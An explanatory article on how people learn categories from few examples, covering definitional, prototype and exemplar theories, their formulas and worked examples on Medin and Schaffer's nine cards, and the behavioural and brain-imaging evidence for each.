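# Prototypes, stereotypes and generalisation from few examples

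## What does it take to learn a concept from examples?

In concept learning, a person, an animal or a machine draws general knowledge from a limited number of cases and applies it to new ones. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about what a concept is, and experimental psychologists have studied since the 1920s how people acquire one. Suppose a child has met three dogs: a neighbour's Labrador, a spaniel in the park and an aunt's terrier. The child then sees a fourth animal, which is grey, shaggy and bigger than the other three, and has to decide whether it is a dog.

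Dogs form a *category*, a set of things that people treat as alike. The child's *concept* of a dog is the stored knowledge that lets her recognise members of the category and reason about them. She can compare the shaggy animal with the dogs she knows by their *features*, which are properties such as having four legs, having fur or barking. Two animals are more *similar* the more features they share and the fewer they differ on. If she decides that the shaggy animal is a dog, she *generalises*, applying what she learned from some cases to a new one.

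Similarity affects how far a generalisation spreads. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) describes someone who, after a bite from a stranger's German shepherd, grows anxious around other large dogs but stays comfortable with the neighbour's chihuahua. When people recognise a thing, they also form expectations about parts of it they have not inspected. In Noba's open textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts*, a person who hears that one projector has a halogen bulb is likely to expect the same of other projectors.

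The child can do all this without remembering everything about her three dogs. She can forget the colour of the Labrador's collar and the weather on the day she met it. Storing less information than the cases contain is *compression*, which is *lossy* when some of the discarded information can't be recovered. Information theory describes the trade-off with two quantities, the rate (how many bits the stored description uses) and the distortion (how much the cases rebuilt from that description differ from the originals).

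In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch (1978) wrote that the task of a category system is to give "maximum information with the least cognitive effort". Very fine categories allow more predictions, but coarse ones take less effort to use. Categories offer a good trade-off between the two only because some features tend to occur together. Wings, for example, go with feathers more often than with fur. If features combined at random, a child could learn nothing about a fourth dog from seeing three.

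In one experiment, Rosch's group took outline drawings of two objects, matched them for size and orientation, laid one over the other and drew the average outline. People could identify the average when both objects were, say, cars, but not when the objects shared only a broader category such as *vehicle*. Narrowing the category to sports cars made the average no easier to identify. So an average can stand for a category only when the category's members are alike enough.

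These terms also apply to how we think about people. A *stereotype* is a belief about what members of a group are like, which the believer applies to individual members. In everyday speech the word usually implies that the belief is false or unkind, but here it implies nothing about accuracy. The belief that Dutch people are tall is a stereotype that is true on average but wrong about many Dutch people. The belief that red-haired people have hot tempers is also a stereotype, whether or not it is true.

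Machines face the child's problem too. A *neural network* is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which there can be billions. During *training*, a procedure feeds the network one example after another, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Partway through its arithmetic, the network represents each input as a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Similar inputs get nearby embeddings, so two photographs of spaniels end up close together and far from a photograph of a lorry. A *language model* is a neural network whose basic training task is to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models that have had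 further training. Experiments are needed to find out whether an embedding has much in common with a child's concept.

### Concepts as definitions

The oldest answer is that the child stores a definition. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, trace this answer to Aristotle in philosophy and to a 1920 monograph by Clark Hull in experimental psychology. On this view, a concept is a list of features that are singly necessary (every member has each feature) and jointly sufficient (anything with all the features is a member). For example, a square is a closed figure with four sides of equal length and equal angles. Any figure with all these features is a square, but if one were dropped from the list, things that are not squares would also qualify.

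The features must be essential as well as universal. Smith and Medin take the concept *bachelor*, with the features male and unmarried, and suppose that no bachelor happens to wear a wedding band. Every bachelor would then lack a band, just as every bachelor is unmarried, but lacking one would not be part of what a bachelor is. Most versions of the view add that a narrower concept contains the defining features of the broader one, so whatever defines *bird* also appears in the definition of *robin*.

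If this is right, learning from examples means finding the set of features that every dog has and no other animal has in full. Once the child knows that set, every animal either is a dog or isn't, and no dog is more of a dog than another. Hull and the psychologists after him mostly designed their experiments to fit this view. They made up categories of visual forms and controlled which features appeared in every member, so there was always a rule for participants to find.

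Ordinary words can be hard to define by features that every example shares. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Not all games involve competition between players, since solitaire has only one, and ring-a-ring-a-roses has no winner. Amusement doesn't define games either, because professional footballers may not play for amusement, and whistling can be amusing but is not a game. Wittgenstein proposed that *family resemblance* holds such a category together, meaning that each member shares some features with some of the others, but few or no features are common to all.

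Smith and Medin thought the apparent lack of defining features for games was a good argument against the view that concepts have definitions, but not a disproof. They pointed out that saying games have no defining features amounts to saying that nobody has found them yet, and one convincing proposal would refute that. People may also have searched among visible features when they should have considered abstract or functional ones.

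Another objection to the idea that concepts are definitions is that people can have a concept while holding badly mistaken beliefs about what makes something fall under it. People once believed that smallpox came from evil spirits or divine punishment. Following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Laurence and Margolis (1999) explain in *Concepts and Cognitive Science* that those people were wrong about the same disease that doctors later came to understand. If those beliefs had defined their concept, they would have been right about some other, imaginary illness.

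Direct tests have found little evidence that the mind stores concepts as definitions. Laurence and Margolis describe an experiment in which Walter Kintsch had people listen to sentences and respond as soon as they heard a particular speech sound. Earlier work had shown that people respond more slowly just after a rare word, presumably because the word takes more effort to process. If people understand "convince" through the definition "cause to believe", it should take more effort than "believe", yet Kintsch's listeners were no slower after the supposedly more complex words. Defenders of definitions can answer that a familiar definition works as a single unit and takes no extra effort to use, so the result is evidence against their view but doesn't refute it.

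### Typicality

Rosch challenged the assumption that all members of a category are equally good examples of it. If a concept is a definition, it should make little sense to ask how good an example of a dog a particular dog is. In 1973 she had people rate six items from each of eight categories and found that they gave reliable answers. In a larger study, *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) had 209 students rate 50 to 60 members of each of ten common categories, including fruit, bird, furniture and weapon, on a seven-point scale where 1 meant a very good example. The instructions told them that a retriever or a German shepherd is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese a less doggy one, and that the question had nothing to do with which breed they liked.

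When Rosch split the students at random into two halves and compared their average ratings, the correlation was 0.97 or higher for every category (1 would be perfect agreement). Students from the east and west coasts of the United States agreed nearly as well, with correlations of 0.92 or above. An item's *typicality* is how good an example of its category people judge it to be. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

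Typicality also predicts behaviour in tasks that involve no rating, which suggests that the students' ratings did not merely reflect a willingness to put numbers on almost anything. People confirm "a robin is a bird" faster than the same sentence about a less typical bird. Children learn the good examples of a category before the poor ones, and adults who list the members of a category tend to produce the typical ones first. Typicality even affects grammar. Rosch noted in 1978 that English speakers can call a penguin "technically a bird" but cannot properly say that of a robin.

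### Family resemblance

Where does typicality come from? Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, put Wittgenstein's idea into numbers. They took six categories of 20 items each and gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to write down its attributes, with 20 students to an item. Each attribute then earned a score from 1 to 20, the number of items in the category that had it. If ten of the twenty pieces of furniture have legs, "has legs" is worth ten points to each of them. An item's family resemblance is the sum of the scores of all its attributes:

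F(item) = Σ n(a), over every attribute a of the item,

where n(a) is the number of items in the category with attribute a. An item does well by having attributes that are common in its category, even if no single attribute is common to all of them.

Ranking the items by this score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by typicality, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The lists also supported Wittgenstein's view of definitions. In four of the six categories only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Some of these shared attributes were no use for defining the category. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of many other things.

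Rosch and Mervis noticed that people who heard these results often refused to believe them and felt sure that common features must exist. The five most typical fruits had 16 attributes in common, while the five least typical had none. For clothing, the counts were 21 and zero. So someone who hears "fruit" and thinks of apples and oranges will find plenty of shared features, and may assume that all fruits have them.

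Typical members of a category also have less in common with members of other categories. This can be measured with *cue validity*, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature. If 90 of every 100 barking animals a child meets are dogs, barking has a cue validity of 0.9 for *dog*. Having four legs has a much lower cue validity, because cats and horses have four legs too. Rosch and Mervis argued that the most typical members are those whose features have the highest total cue validity. When they asked another 400 students to name three categories for each item, the more typical an item was, the more clearly it belonged to one category, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.83.

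These findings are only correlations, because researchers can't change the attributes of fruit. So Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings and controlled how many letters each string shared with the others. People learned the strings with more family resemblance more easily, identified them faster afterwards and rated them as more typical. This result is the best reason to think that overlap among features causes typicality.

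### Uncertain boundaries

A definition should also set a sharp boundary between members and non-members, and McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, tested whether people's categories have one. Thirty Princeton students judged whether the item belonged to the category in 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, then repeated the task in a second session. They agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers on clear cases, such as that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. On items of middling typicality, such as bookends as furniture, they disagreed with one another and often reversed their earlier answers. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* reports that reversals reached 22 per cent for borderline items. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets with no clear boundary.

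Smith and Medin also had replies to this. Many adults may be unsure whether a tomato is a fruit because their definition of "fruit" is incomplete and lacks a feature that would decide it. Or "fruit" may have two definitions, a botanical one about seeds and a kitchen one about a food's role in a meal.

Both replies explain why people hesitate, but they explain the pattern of the hesitation less well. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) reanalysed the 1978 data and found that the chance that people accept an item as a member of a category rises along a curve with its typicality, much as if they said yes whenever its similarity to the category passed a slightly varying threshold. A gap in a definition gives no reason to expect such a curve. Hampton also found systematic departures from the curve, and traced some of them to unfamiliar items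 and to items that people merely associate with the category.

### What the ratings leave open

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, showed that graded ratings do not prove a concept has no definition. They repeated Rosch's rating experiment with the usual categories, such as fruit and vehicle, and added some that have definitions, including *odd number* and *even number*. Participants rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, and were quicker to confirm that the higher-rated ones were odd. In a third experiment, new participants said, when asked, that being an odd number is not a matter of degree, but they still gave graded ratings.

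Armstrong and colleagues considered the possibility that people have two kinds of knowledge about a category, a core that determines what belongs and a quick procedure for recognising members that works better on some than on others. If so, numbers and squares could still have definitions. For fruit or furniture, the case against a definition has to rest on other evidence, mainly the attribute lists, which contain almost nothing common to all members, and the answers that changed between sessions. This evidence is strong enough to show that definitions are a poor general account of everyday concepts, though Smith and Medin were right that it cannot rule out a definition nobody has thought of yet.

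Suppose the child has no definition of a dog. She might keep a *prototype*, a single summary such as the average of the dogs she has met. Or she might keep *exemplars*, separate memories of the Labrador, the spaniel and the terrier, each labelled "dog". We can't tell which she uses from typicality ratings, because a typical dog is close to both the average and many remembered dogs. Rosch complained in 1978 that readers kept missing this. She wrote that speaking of *the* prototype of a natural category was "a convenient grammatical fiction" for judgments of typicality. People could learn which members are typical by counting how often features occur, by storing exemplars and matching new items to them, or by being told ("Now that's a real coat").

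Taylor and colleagues began their collaboration hoping to find out whether people generalise from integrated summaries or work out an answer on the spot from separate memories. They came to agree that both probably happen, and warned against inferring the mechanism from the behaviour, since either could produce a correct answer about the fourth dog. To separate the two accounts, an experimenter needs cases where they lead to different predictions, such as an animal that is far from the average dog but almost identical to one particular dog the child remembers.

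## How do prototype and exemplar models classify a new case?

A test case can distinguish between the prototype and exemplar accounts only if each is precise enough to yield a prediction. In the 1970s psychologists began to write both as formulas. Both represent a thing as a point in a space with one axis for each feature, and measure how different two things are by the distance between their points. They differ in which points they assume the learner remembers.

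Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, devised a set of nine cards, divided into two categories, on which the formulas give different results. The cards varied in four features: colour (red or green), shape (triangle or circle), size (large or small) and number of figures (one or two). If 1 stands for the first value of each feature and 0 for the second, 1110 is a card with two large red triangles and 1010 is a card with two large red circles.

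| Category | Cards |
|---|---|
| A | 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111 |
| B | 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000 |

The value 1 is more common in A than in B on every feature, but no feature has the same value on all the A cards or all the B cards, so neither category has a definition.

### The prototype model

Stephen Reed gave the prototype model its most general early form in 1972. It works in three steps:

1. Average the members of each category, feature by feature. Four of the five A cards have a 1 for colour, so A's average on colour is 0.8. The whole average is (0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6) for A and (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for B.
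2. Measure the distance from the new card x to each average P:

   d(x, P) = Σ w(m) × |x(m) − P(m)|, over every feature m,

   where the weight w(m) stands for how much attention the learner pays to that feature.
3. Put the card in the category whose average is nearer.

With all weights equal to 1, card 1110 is 1.4 from A's average and 2.25 from B's. Card 1010 is 1.6 from A's average and also 2.25 from B's. Both cards go to A, but 1110 belongs there more clearly.

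Changing the weights can't reverse this. The two cards differ only in shape, and on shape A's average is 0.6 and B's is 0.5, so swapping the circles for triangles brings a card nearer to A's average and leaves its distance from B's unchanged. If the learner ignores shape, the cards tie. So any model of this kind rates 1110 at least as good an A as 1010.

Some features can't be averaged sensibly. Medin and Schaffer point out that people who have seen red things and blue things don't behave as if they had seen purple ones. For such features the prototype can take the most common value instead, which makes A's prototype 1111 and B's 0000. The card 1110 then differs from A's prototype in one feature and from B's in three, while 1010 differs from each in two, so a learner who weights the features equally could only guess.

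### Exemplar models

In Medin and Schaffer's own *context model*, the learner keeps the individual cards with their labels and computes no average. A new card works as a cue that brings similar stored cards to mind. The similarity between two cards starts at 1, and each feature on which they differ multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. The chance of answering A is the summed similarity to the A cards as a share of the summed similarity to all the cards:

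P(A | x) = Σ S(x, a) / [Σ S(x, a) + Σ S(x, b)],

where a runs over the stored A cards and b over the stored B cards. Suppose that every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. Two cards that differ on one feature then have a similarity of 0.2, cards that differ on two have 0.04, and so on.

| Stored card | Similarity to 1110 | Similarity to 1010 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1110 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A: 1010 | 0.2 | 1 |
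| A: 1011 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| A: 1101 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| A: 0111 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| **Sum for A** | **1.32** | **1.416** |
| B: 1100 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| B: 0110 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| B: 0001 | 0.0016 | 0.008 |
| B: 0000 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| **Sum for B** | **0.4096** | **0.128** |
| **Chance of answering A** | **0.76** | **0.92** |

This order is the reverse of the prototype model's. The card 1010 has two near neighbours, 1110 and 1011, and both are in A. The card 1110 has three near neighbours, but two of them, 1100 and 0110, are in B. With equal attention to all four features, 1010 keeps its advantage for any multiplier up to about 0.8, not just 0.2.

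Near neighbours matter so much because each mismatch multiplies a stored card's similarity to the new card by 0.2. One stored card that is one mismatch away and another that is three away together contribute 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208. Two stored cards that are each two mismatches away contribute only 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, although the average distance is the same. Multiplication also lets one important difference outweigh many similarities. Medin and Schaffer's example is a mannequin, which resembles a human being in most respects but nobody takes for one. If the multiplier for a mismatch on being alive is close to 0, the other resemblances hardly count.

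Robert Nosofsky's *generalised context model* of 1986 extends the idea to features that vary by degree, such as height. It first measures the weighted distance d(x, y) between the new case and each stored case, much as Reed's model does for averages, and then turns the distance into a similarity:

S(x, y) = exp(−c × d(x, y)).

Similarity is 1 at zero distance and falls exponentially as distance grows, a pattern Roger Shepard found in many studies of generalisation. The constant c sets how steeply it falls, and the attention weights add up to 1. For two-valued features, this is equivalent to the context model, because adding distances inside an exponential is the same as multiplying similarities. With four equal weights of 0.25 and c at about 6.4, each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. If the learner puts all the weight on colour, any two red cards count as identical.

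### What people did with the nine cards

Medin and Schaffer showed the cards one at a time to 32 volunteers, who guessed A or B and then learned whether they were right. Training stopped after one pass without errors or after 16 passes, and only 19 people managed a pass without errors. On average, people made 4.9 errors on 1110 and 3.3 on 1010, a gap too large to put down to chance. Card 1110 was harder to learn even though it is closer to A's average, as the context model predicts.

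In a later test without feedback, people put 1010 in A 88 per cent of the time and 1110 in A 78 per cent, a difference that could be chance. Medin and Schaffer's four best-fitting multipliers for the test answers were all between 0.14 and 0.18, close to the 0.2 used above.

They then repeated the design with schematic faces that differed in eye height, eye separation, nose length and mouth height. People again made fewer errors on the face coded 1010 than on 1110 (4.2 against 5.5), but the difference was reliable only among the 14 who mastered the task. All 14 also responded faster to 1010 in a final speeded phase.

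The experiment does give evidence against prototypes, but that evidence comes mainly from learning errors for one pair of cards. A rival model that adds up the evidence from each feature and gives a bonus to cards people have seen before predicted the rank order of the test answers almost as well as the context model, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.81. Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues (2016), in *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs*, calculated how well the experiment could be expected to tell the two models apart. It ranked near the bottom third when compared with the 933 designs that met the same constraints. When they ran the original and the best design with 60 people each, the best design was as informative with about 10 participants as the original was with about 30.

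Another objection, from J. David Smith and John Paul Minda, is that the categories on the cards are tiny, ambiguous and notoriously hard to learn. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018) report this complaint in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, and say that more than 30 experiments have used the same five-against-four structure. In one experiment, only 36 of 96 people got through the nine items without an error in 32 attempts. Natural categories such as birds have many members that overlap far more. People may have memorised the cards because there was so little in them to summarise.

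### One scale from averages to instances

Zubek and Kuncheva argue that the long dispute between prototype and exemplar models has hidden how alike they are. Mathematically, prototypes and exemplars are both points in the same space, and the models differ only in how many points they keep for each category. A prototype model keeps one and an exemplar model keeps one for each case, but a learner could also keep two or three.

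The nine cards show what an intermediate number does. Suppose the learner splits A into the cards 1110, 1010 and 1011 and the cards 1101 and 0111, and splits B into 1100 and 0110 on one side and 0001 and 0000 on the other. She keeps only the average of each group. The exemplar formula works on these averages too, if each one counts as many times as it has members. With the same multiplier of 0.2 it gives these chances of answering A:

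| Points kept for each category | Card 1110 | Card 1010 |
|---|---|---|
| One average | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Two averages | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Every card | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Two averages are enough to put 1010 ahead, so Medin and Schaffer's result counts against a single average per category but doesn't show that people store every case in memory.

*Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) describes learning a category in statistical terms, as estimating how likely the category is to produce any given thing. A prototype model assumes a fixed shape, such as a bell curve around the average, and only has to learn where to centre it. An exemplar model places a small bump on every known case and adds the bumps up, so the total can take almost any shape. *Mixture models*, which add up a few bell curves, fall between the two.

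### Models that choose the number of points

How many points should a learner keep? John Anderson's *rational model* of 1991 makes the number depend on the cases. It sorts cases into *clusters*, groups that each have their own summary. When a new case arrives, the model works out how probable it is that the case belongs to each existing cluster and how probable it is that the case starts a new one, and takes the likeliest option. Before it considers any features, these probabilities are

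P(cluster k) = c × n(k) / [(1 − c) + c × n] and P(new cluster) = (1 − c) / [(1 − c) + c × n],

where n is the number of cases so far, n(k) is the number in cluster k, and c here is a *coupling* constant between 0 and 1. After nine cases with a coupling of 0.5, a new cluster has a prior probability of 0.1 and a cluster with six members has 0.6. The model then multiplies each figure by how likely the case's features are in that cluster. So big clusters attract new cases, but a case that fits none of them can still stand alone. With a coupling of 0 every case gets its own cluster, which is an exemplar model.

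The SUSTAIN model, proposed by Love, Medin and Gureckis in 2004, adds clusters when it makes mistakes. It starts with a single cluster centred on the first case. Each later case goes to the cluster it most resembles, and that cluster alone predicts the label. After a correct prediction, the cluster's centre moves a small part of the way towards the case, about 9 per cent in the fit to all their data. After a wrong one, the model creates a new cluster centred on the misjudged case.

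Suppose SUSTAIN has one cluster of small birds and another of four-legged mammals, and is then shown a bat. The bat is small, has wings and can fly, so the model predicts that it is a bird. When the model receives the correct label, it creates a new cluster for the bat and will assign the next bat to that cluster.

Love and colleagues also use spoons to show why a single average can describe a category poorly. Spoons tend to be either large and wooden or small and steel. Their average is a medium-sized spoon of mixed materials, which hardly any real spoon resembles. Two clusters describe spoons well, but SUSTAIN adds the second only if treating all spoons alike leads to an error.

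In the rational model, the clusters reflect the statistics of the cases, whatever the learner wants to predict, and a prediction draws on all the clusters in proportion to their probability. In SUSTAIN, the clusters depend on the task as well, because learners' errors depend on what they are asked to predict. The clusters can also depend on the order in which the cases arrive, as human learning does.

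A learner could store several levels of detail at once. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that builds a tree, with individual cases at the tips and broader summaries at the branches. Given the nine cards, the program made almost the same predictions as the context model, including the advantage of 1010 over 1110. A program that computes averages can therefore reproduce the result that made exemplar models famous.

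### Exceptions, memory load and unseen averages

The models differ most sharply over exceptions. In Medin and Schaffer's first experiment, category A contained 1111, 1010 and 0101, and category B contained 0000, 1011 and 0100. The card 1011 looks like an A, but it belongs to B. A prototype model in effect gives each feature some number of points, adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off. No choice of points can classify all six cards correctly. Between them, the A cards 1010 and 0101 have exactly one 1 on each feature, and so do the B cards 1011 and 0100, so the two pairs must have the same total score. That is impossible if both A cards are above the cut-off and both B cards are below it.

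People found 1011 the hardest card, but 27 of the 32 learned to sort all six without error. A prototype model can match this performance only by adding a separate memory for individual items. The context model needs no addition. With a multiplier of 0.2, it puts 1011 in B with a probability of 0.71, mainly because the card matches its own stored copy. In SUSTAIN, an exception like this can get its own cluster, as the bat did.

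An average also leaves out how much the members vary. Zubek and Kuncheva give the example of a sphere halfway in size between a typical basketball and a typical watermelon. It is more likely to be a watermelon, because watermelons vary more in size. The two averages alone don't favour either answer, but a memory of individual watermelons would include some near that size.

Exemplar models need more memory than prototype models. For the nine cards, a prototype model stores eight numbers, four for each average, and would still store eight after a thousand cards. An exemplar model stores 36 and adds four with every new card. Critics, including Rosch, have doubted that people could store every case and consult them all. Medin and Schaffer replied that people don't need to consult them all. If a new card brings one stored card to mind, with a probability proportional to its similarity to the new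 card, and the person gives that card's label, the chance of answering A is the same as if they had consulted every card. Medin and Schaffer also don't assume that memories are complete. Someone testing the idea that red cards are As may store little about shape.

Storing more information than the present task needs can also help with later tasks. A child learning to tell dogs from cats could ignore whether an animal is tame, since both usually are. Medin and Schaffer point out that she would then lack that information when she had to tell dogs from wolves.

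Exemplar models can correctly classify an average that nobody has studied, even though, unlike prototype models, they don't store it. The average A card, 1111, was not among the nine studied cards, but it differs from four of the five A cards in only one feature and from every B card in at least two. The context model with a multiplier of 0.2 puts it in A with a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.76 for 1110, which people had studied. Nosofsky and Johansen explain that a prototype may closely resemble many stored cases, while a studied case may closely resemble only itself. In the experiment, people put 1111 in A 94 per cent of the time, and none of them recognised it as new.

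Forgetting doesn't clearly separate the models either, because both can explain why people's accuracy falls faster on studied cases than on averages they never saw. Prototype theorists suppose that memories of single cases fade sooner than the summary. In the context model, forgetting makes stored cases harder to tell apart, which raises the multiplier for a mismatch. If the multiplier rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the chance of a correct answer falls from 0.97 to 0.78 for the studied card 1010, and from 0.95 to 0.81 for the unseen 1111. The model thus produces the faster decline for the studied card without computing an average.

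## Do people store summaries or instances?

People can classify the average of a category well without ever having seen it. In *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas*, Michael Posner and Steven Keele (1968) scattered nine dots at random to make a pattern and made distorted copies by shifting the dots. Participants learned to sort distorted copies of three such patterns into three groups, but never saw the originals. In a later test, they sorted the originals about as accurately as the copies they had practised on, and more accurately than new copies.

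Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth (1977) found something similar with descriptions of people. As MacLellan and colleagues describe the experiment, 108 participants read cards about fictional people and decided whether each person belonged to Club 1, Club 2 or neither. Each card gave a surname, age, education, marital status and hobby, but the surname and hobby were irrelevant. Each club had a typical member, and most of its other cards differed from that member on one or two of the three relevant features. The typical members were not among the 132 training cards, but participants classified them more accurately than any card they had studied. Accuracy fell the further a card was from its club's typical member.

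Some of the cards had appeared ten times in training and others only once. People recognised the repeated cards more often, but they classified them no better than the cards they had seen once. This is easy to explain if people keep a summary of each club apart from their memories of particular cards. One weakness of the experiment is that half the participants had read descriptions of the typical members before training, and the published ratings pool both halves. The Hayes-Roths reported that the items ranked in the same order in both halves.

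People's good performance on an average they haven't seen doesn't show whether they store summaries or instances, because exemplar models predict it too, as they did for Medin and Schaffer's average A card. Nosofsky and Johansen argue that a single store of exemplars can also explain why people perform differently on recognition and classification, because people attend to different features in different tasks and distinguish items more finely in some tasks than in others.

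### How answers change with practice

Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, argued that researchers had been studying learners too late in training. Most had fitted their models to answers people gave after long practice on a few items. Smith and Minda followed learners from the beginning and used larger categories.

The items were 14 six-letter nonsense words, split evenly into two categories. In one set, the categories were built around *gafuzi* and *wysero*, which have different letters in every position. The gafuzi category contained gafuzi itself, five words that differed from it by one letter, such as *wafuzi*, and one exception, *wysezo*, which has five letters in common with wysero. The wysero category had the same structure, and its exception had five letters in common with gafuzi. In the longer of two experiments, 16 students classified each word 40 times, or 560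 trials each. The computer whooped after a right answer and buzzed after a wrong one.

Smith and Minda fitted both models to each student's answers in each stretch of 56 trials and measured the remaining error. Over the first 168 trials, the average error was 0.47 for the prototype model and 0.56 for the exemplar model. Over the last 168, it was 0.65 for the prototype model and 0.30 for the exemplar model. Smith and Minda pointed out that Nosofsky had criticised prototype models because of an average gap of 0.059 across 13 studies, which is even smaller than the early gap here. Models in which people used only one or two of the letters fitted far worse than either.

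Early on, students put most of the words in the right category but put the exceptions in the wrong one, and they made no progress with the exceptions over the first three stretches. By about halfway, they were getting the exceptions right on average.

The prototype model's early advantage depends on the categories. When another 16 students learned categories of the same size without exceptions, the model had no reliable early lead, although it had one in a shorter experiment with the same words. When Smith and Minda used small categories that were hard to tell apart, the exemplar model fitted better from early on.

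### The exemplar theorists' reply

Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki (2002), in *Exemplar and Prototype Models Revisited*, replied that Smith and Minda had confused what people store with how they turn it into an answer. Suppose a word is similar enough to the gafuzi category that the exemplar formula gives it a 76 per cent chance of going there. The formula implies that a person who sees the word repeatedly will put it there 76 per cent of the time. But a person might reasonably give the likelier answer nearly every time. The formula can allow for this with an exponent γ, which controls how consistently people choose the likelier category:

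P(A | x) = S(A)^γ / [S(A)^γ + S(B)^γ],

where S(A) and S(B) are the summed similarities to the two categories. With γ = 1 this is the original formula, and as γ grows the answers become more consistent.

The nonsense words show how much difference the exponent makes. The table gives the chance of a correct answer for three words in the gafuzi category, assuming equal attention to all six letters and no random guessing. The multiplier is the one the context model applies to each mismatched letter.

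| Model | gafuzi (average) | wafuzi (one letter changed) | wysezo (exception) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype model | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Exemplar model, multiplier 0.6, γ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Exemplar model, multiplier 0.6, γ = 3 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| Exemplar model, multiplier 0.3, γ = 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

Early learners were mostly right about typical words and mostly wrong about exceptions. The prototype model produces this pattern. Without the exponent, the exemplar model can't match it well, because the chance of a correct answer on wysezo never falls below about 0.39, whatever the multiplier. Smith and Minda's version allowed for random guessing, but guessing only moves the chance of each answer closer to 0.5. With an exponent of 3 and a multiplier of 0.6, the exemplar model produces the early pattern too. If the multiplier then falls to 0.3, meaning the learner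 tells the words apart more sharply, answers on the exception go from usually wrong to usually right, even though the learner still stores the same 14 words.

Smith and Minda's estimates fit this explanation. The sensitivity of their exemplar model rose steadily with practice to an average of 13.5, which makes the multiplier about 0.1 if attention is equal. They also tested their method on 1,000 simulated learners, half using prototypes and half using exemplars, and on average the right model fitted each group better. But the simulated exemplar learners used the formula without the exponent, so the test doesn't cover people who store exemplars and answer consistently.

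Adding the adjustable exponent γ to an exemplar model is less unfair than it may seem, because a prototype model that uses Nosofsky's exponential similarity already has this freedom. Raising exp(−c × d) to the power γ is the same as multiplying c by γ, so increasing c has the same effect as increasing γ. In an exemplar model the two numbers have different effects, because the formula adds up many similarities before it applies the exponent. Nosofsky and Zaki also reported that the exemplar model was better than prototype models at predicting how people classified items they had not studied.

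The reply shows that a learner who stores only instances could produce Smith and Minda's early results, so those results don't establish that beginners store averages. But the prototype model explains the same results just as naturally, so beginners may still store averages.

### Studied and unstudied animals in the scanner

A more direct test compares studied and unstudied items that are equally far from the average. If people store only an average, they should classify both equally well, but if they store instances, they should do better on the items they studied.

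Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, ran this test with cartoon animals that varied in eight features. Participants studied animals labelled "Febble" or "Badoon", each of which differed from its species' prototype in two features, and took a classification test after each of four rounds of study. Across these tests, the 29 people in the analysis correctly classified about 83 per cent of the studied animals and 77 per cent of the new animals at the same distance from the prototype. They were also more accurate on animals closer to the prototype. In a longer final test, the advantage for studied animals was too small to be reliable.

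Bowman and colleagues also recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow. For every test animal, each model gives a number for how closely the animal matches what the learner is supposed to have stored. The two numbers can differ a lot even when the models predict the same answer. For example, the prototype itself perfectly matches a stored prototype but isn't especially close to any animal the participants had studied. The researchers looked for brain regions whose activity rose and fell with one number or the other.

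Earlier studies had disagreed about which model brain activity follows. In *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation* (2013), Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love found brain regions that followed the exemplar model and none that followed the prototype model, although the two models fitted people's answers about equally well. Their participants had learned nine items with the same structure as Medin and Schaffer's cards. Another study, by Bowman and Zeithamova, used categories whose members were closer to their prototypes, and found regions that followed the prototype model but none that followed the exemplar model.

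In the 2020 experiment, both kinds of signal appeared during learning. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and in the front part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, followed the prototype model. Activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex followed the exemplar model. The evidence was stronger for the exemplar regions, where the exemplar model fitted reliably better than the prototype model. The prototype model's lead in the prototype regions was not reliable during learning.

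The time course did not match Smith and Minda's. Bowman and colleagues found no shift from one kind of signal to the other during learning, and they found only prototype signals in the final test. The prototype model best fitted the answers of 56 per cent of people in the second half of learning and 66 per cent in the final test. The two time courses may differ because Bowman's categories had no exceptions that learners needed to memorise.

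The locations of the signals are also uncertain. A 2022 study, *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, used abstract visual patterns from a single category. It found both prototype and exemplar signals within the same people. The prototype signals were mainly in visual and parietal areas, with statistical evidence against any in the hippocampus or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The finding that the two kinds of signal coexist has therefore held up better than any claim about where in the brain each one is.

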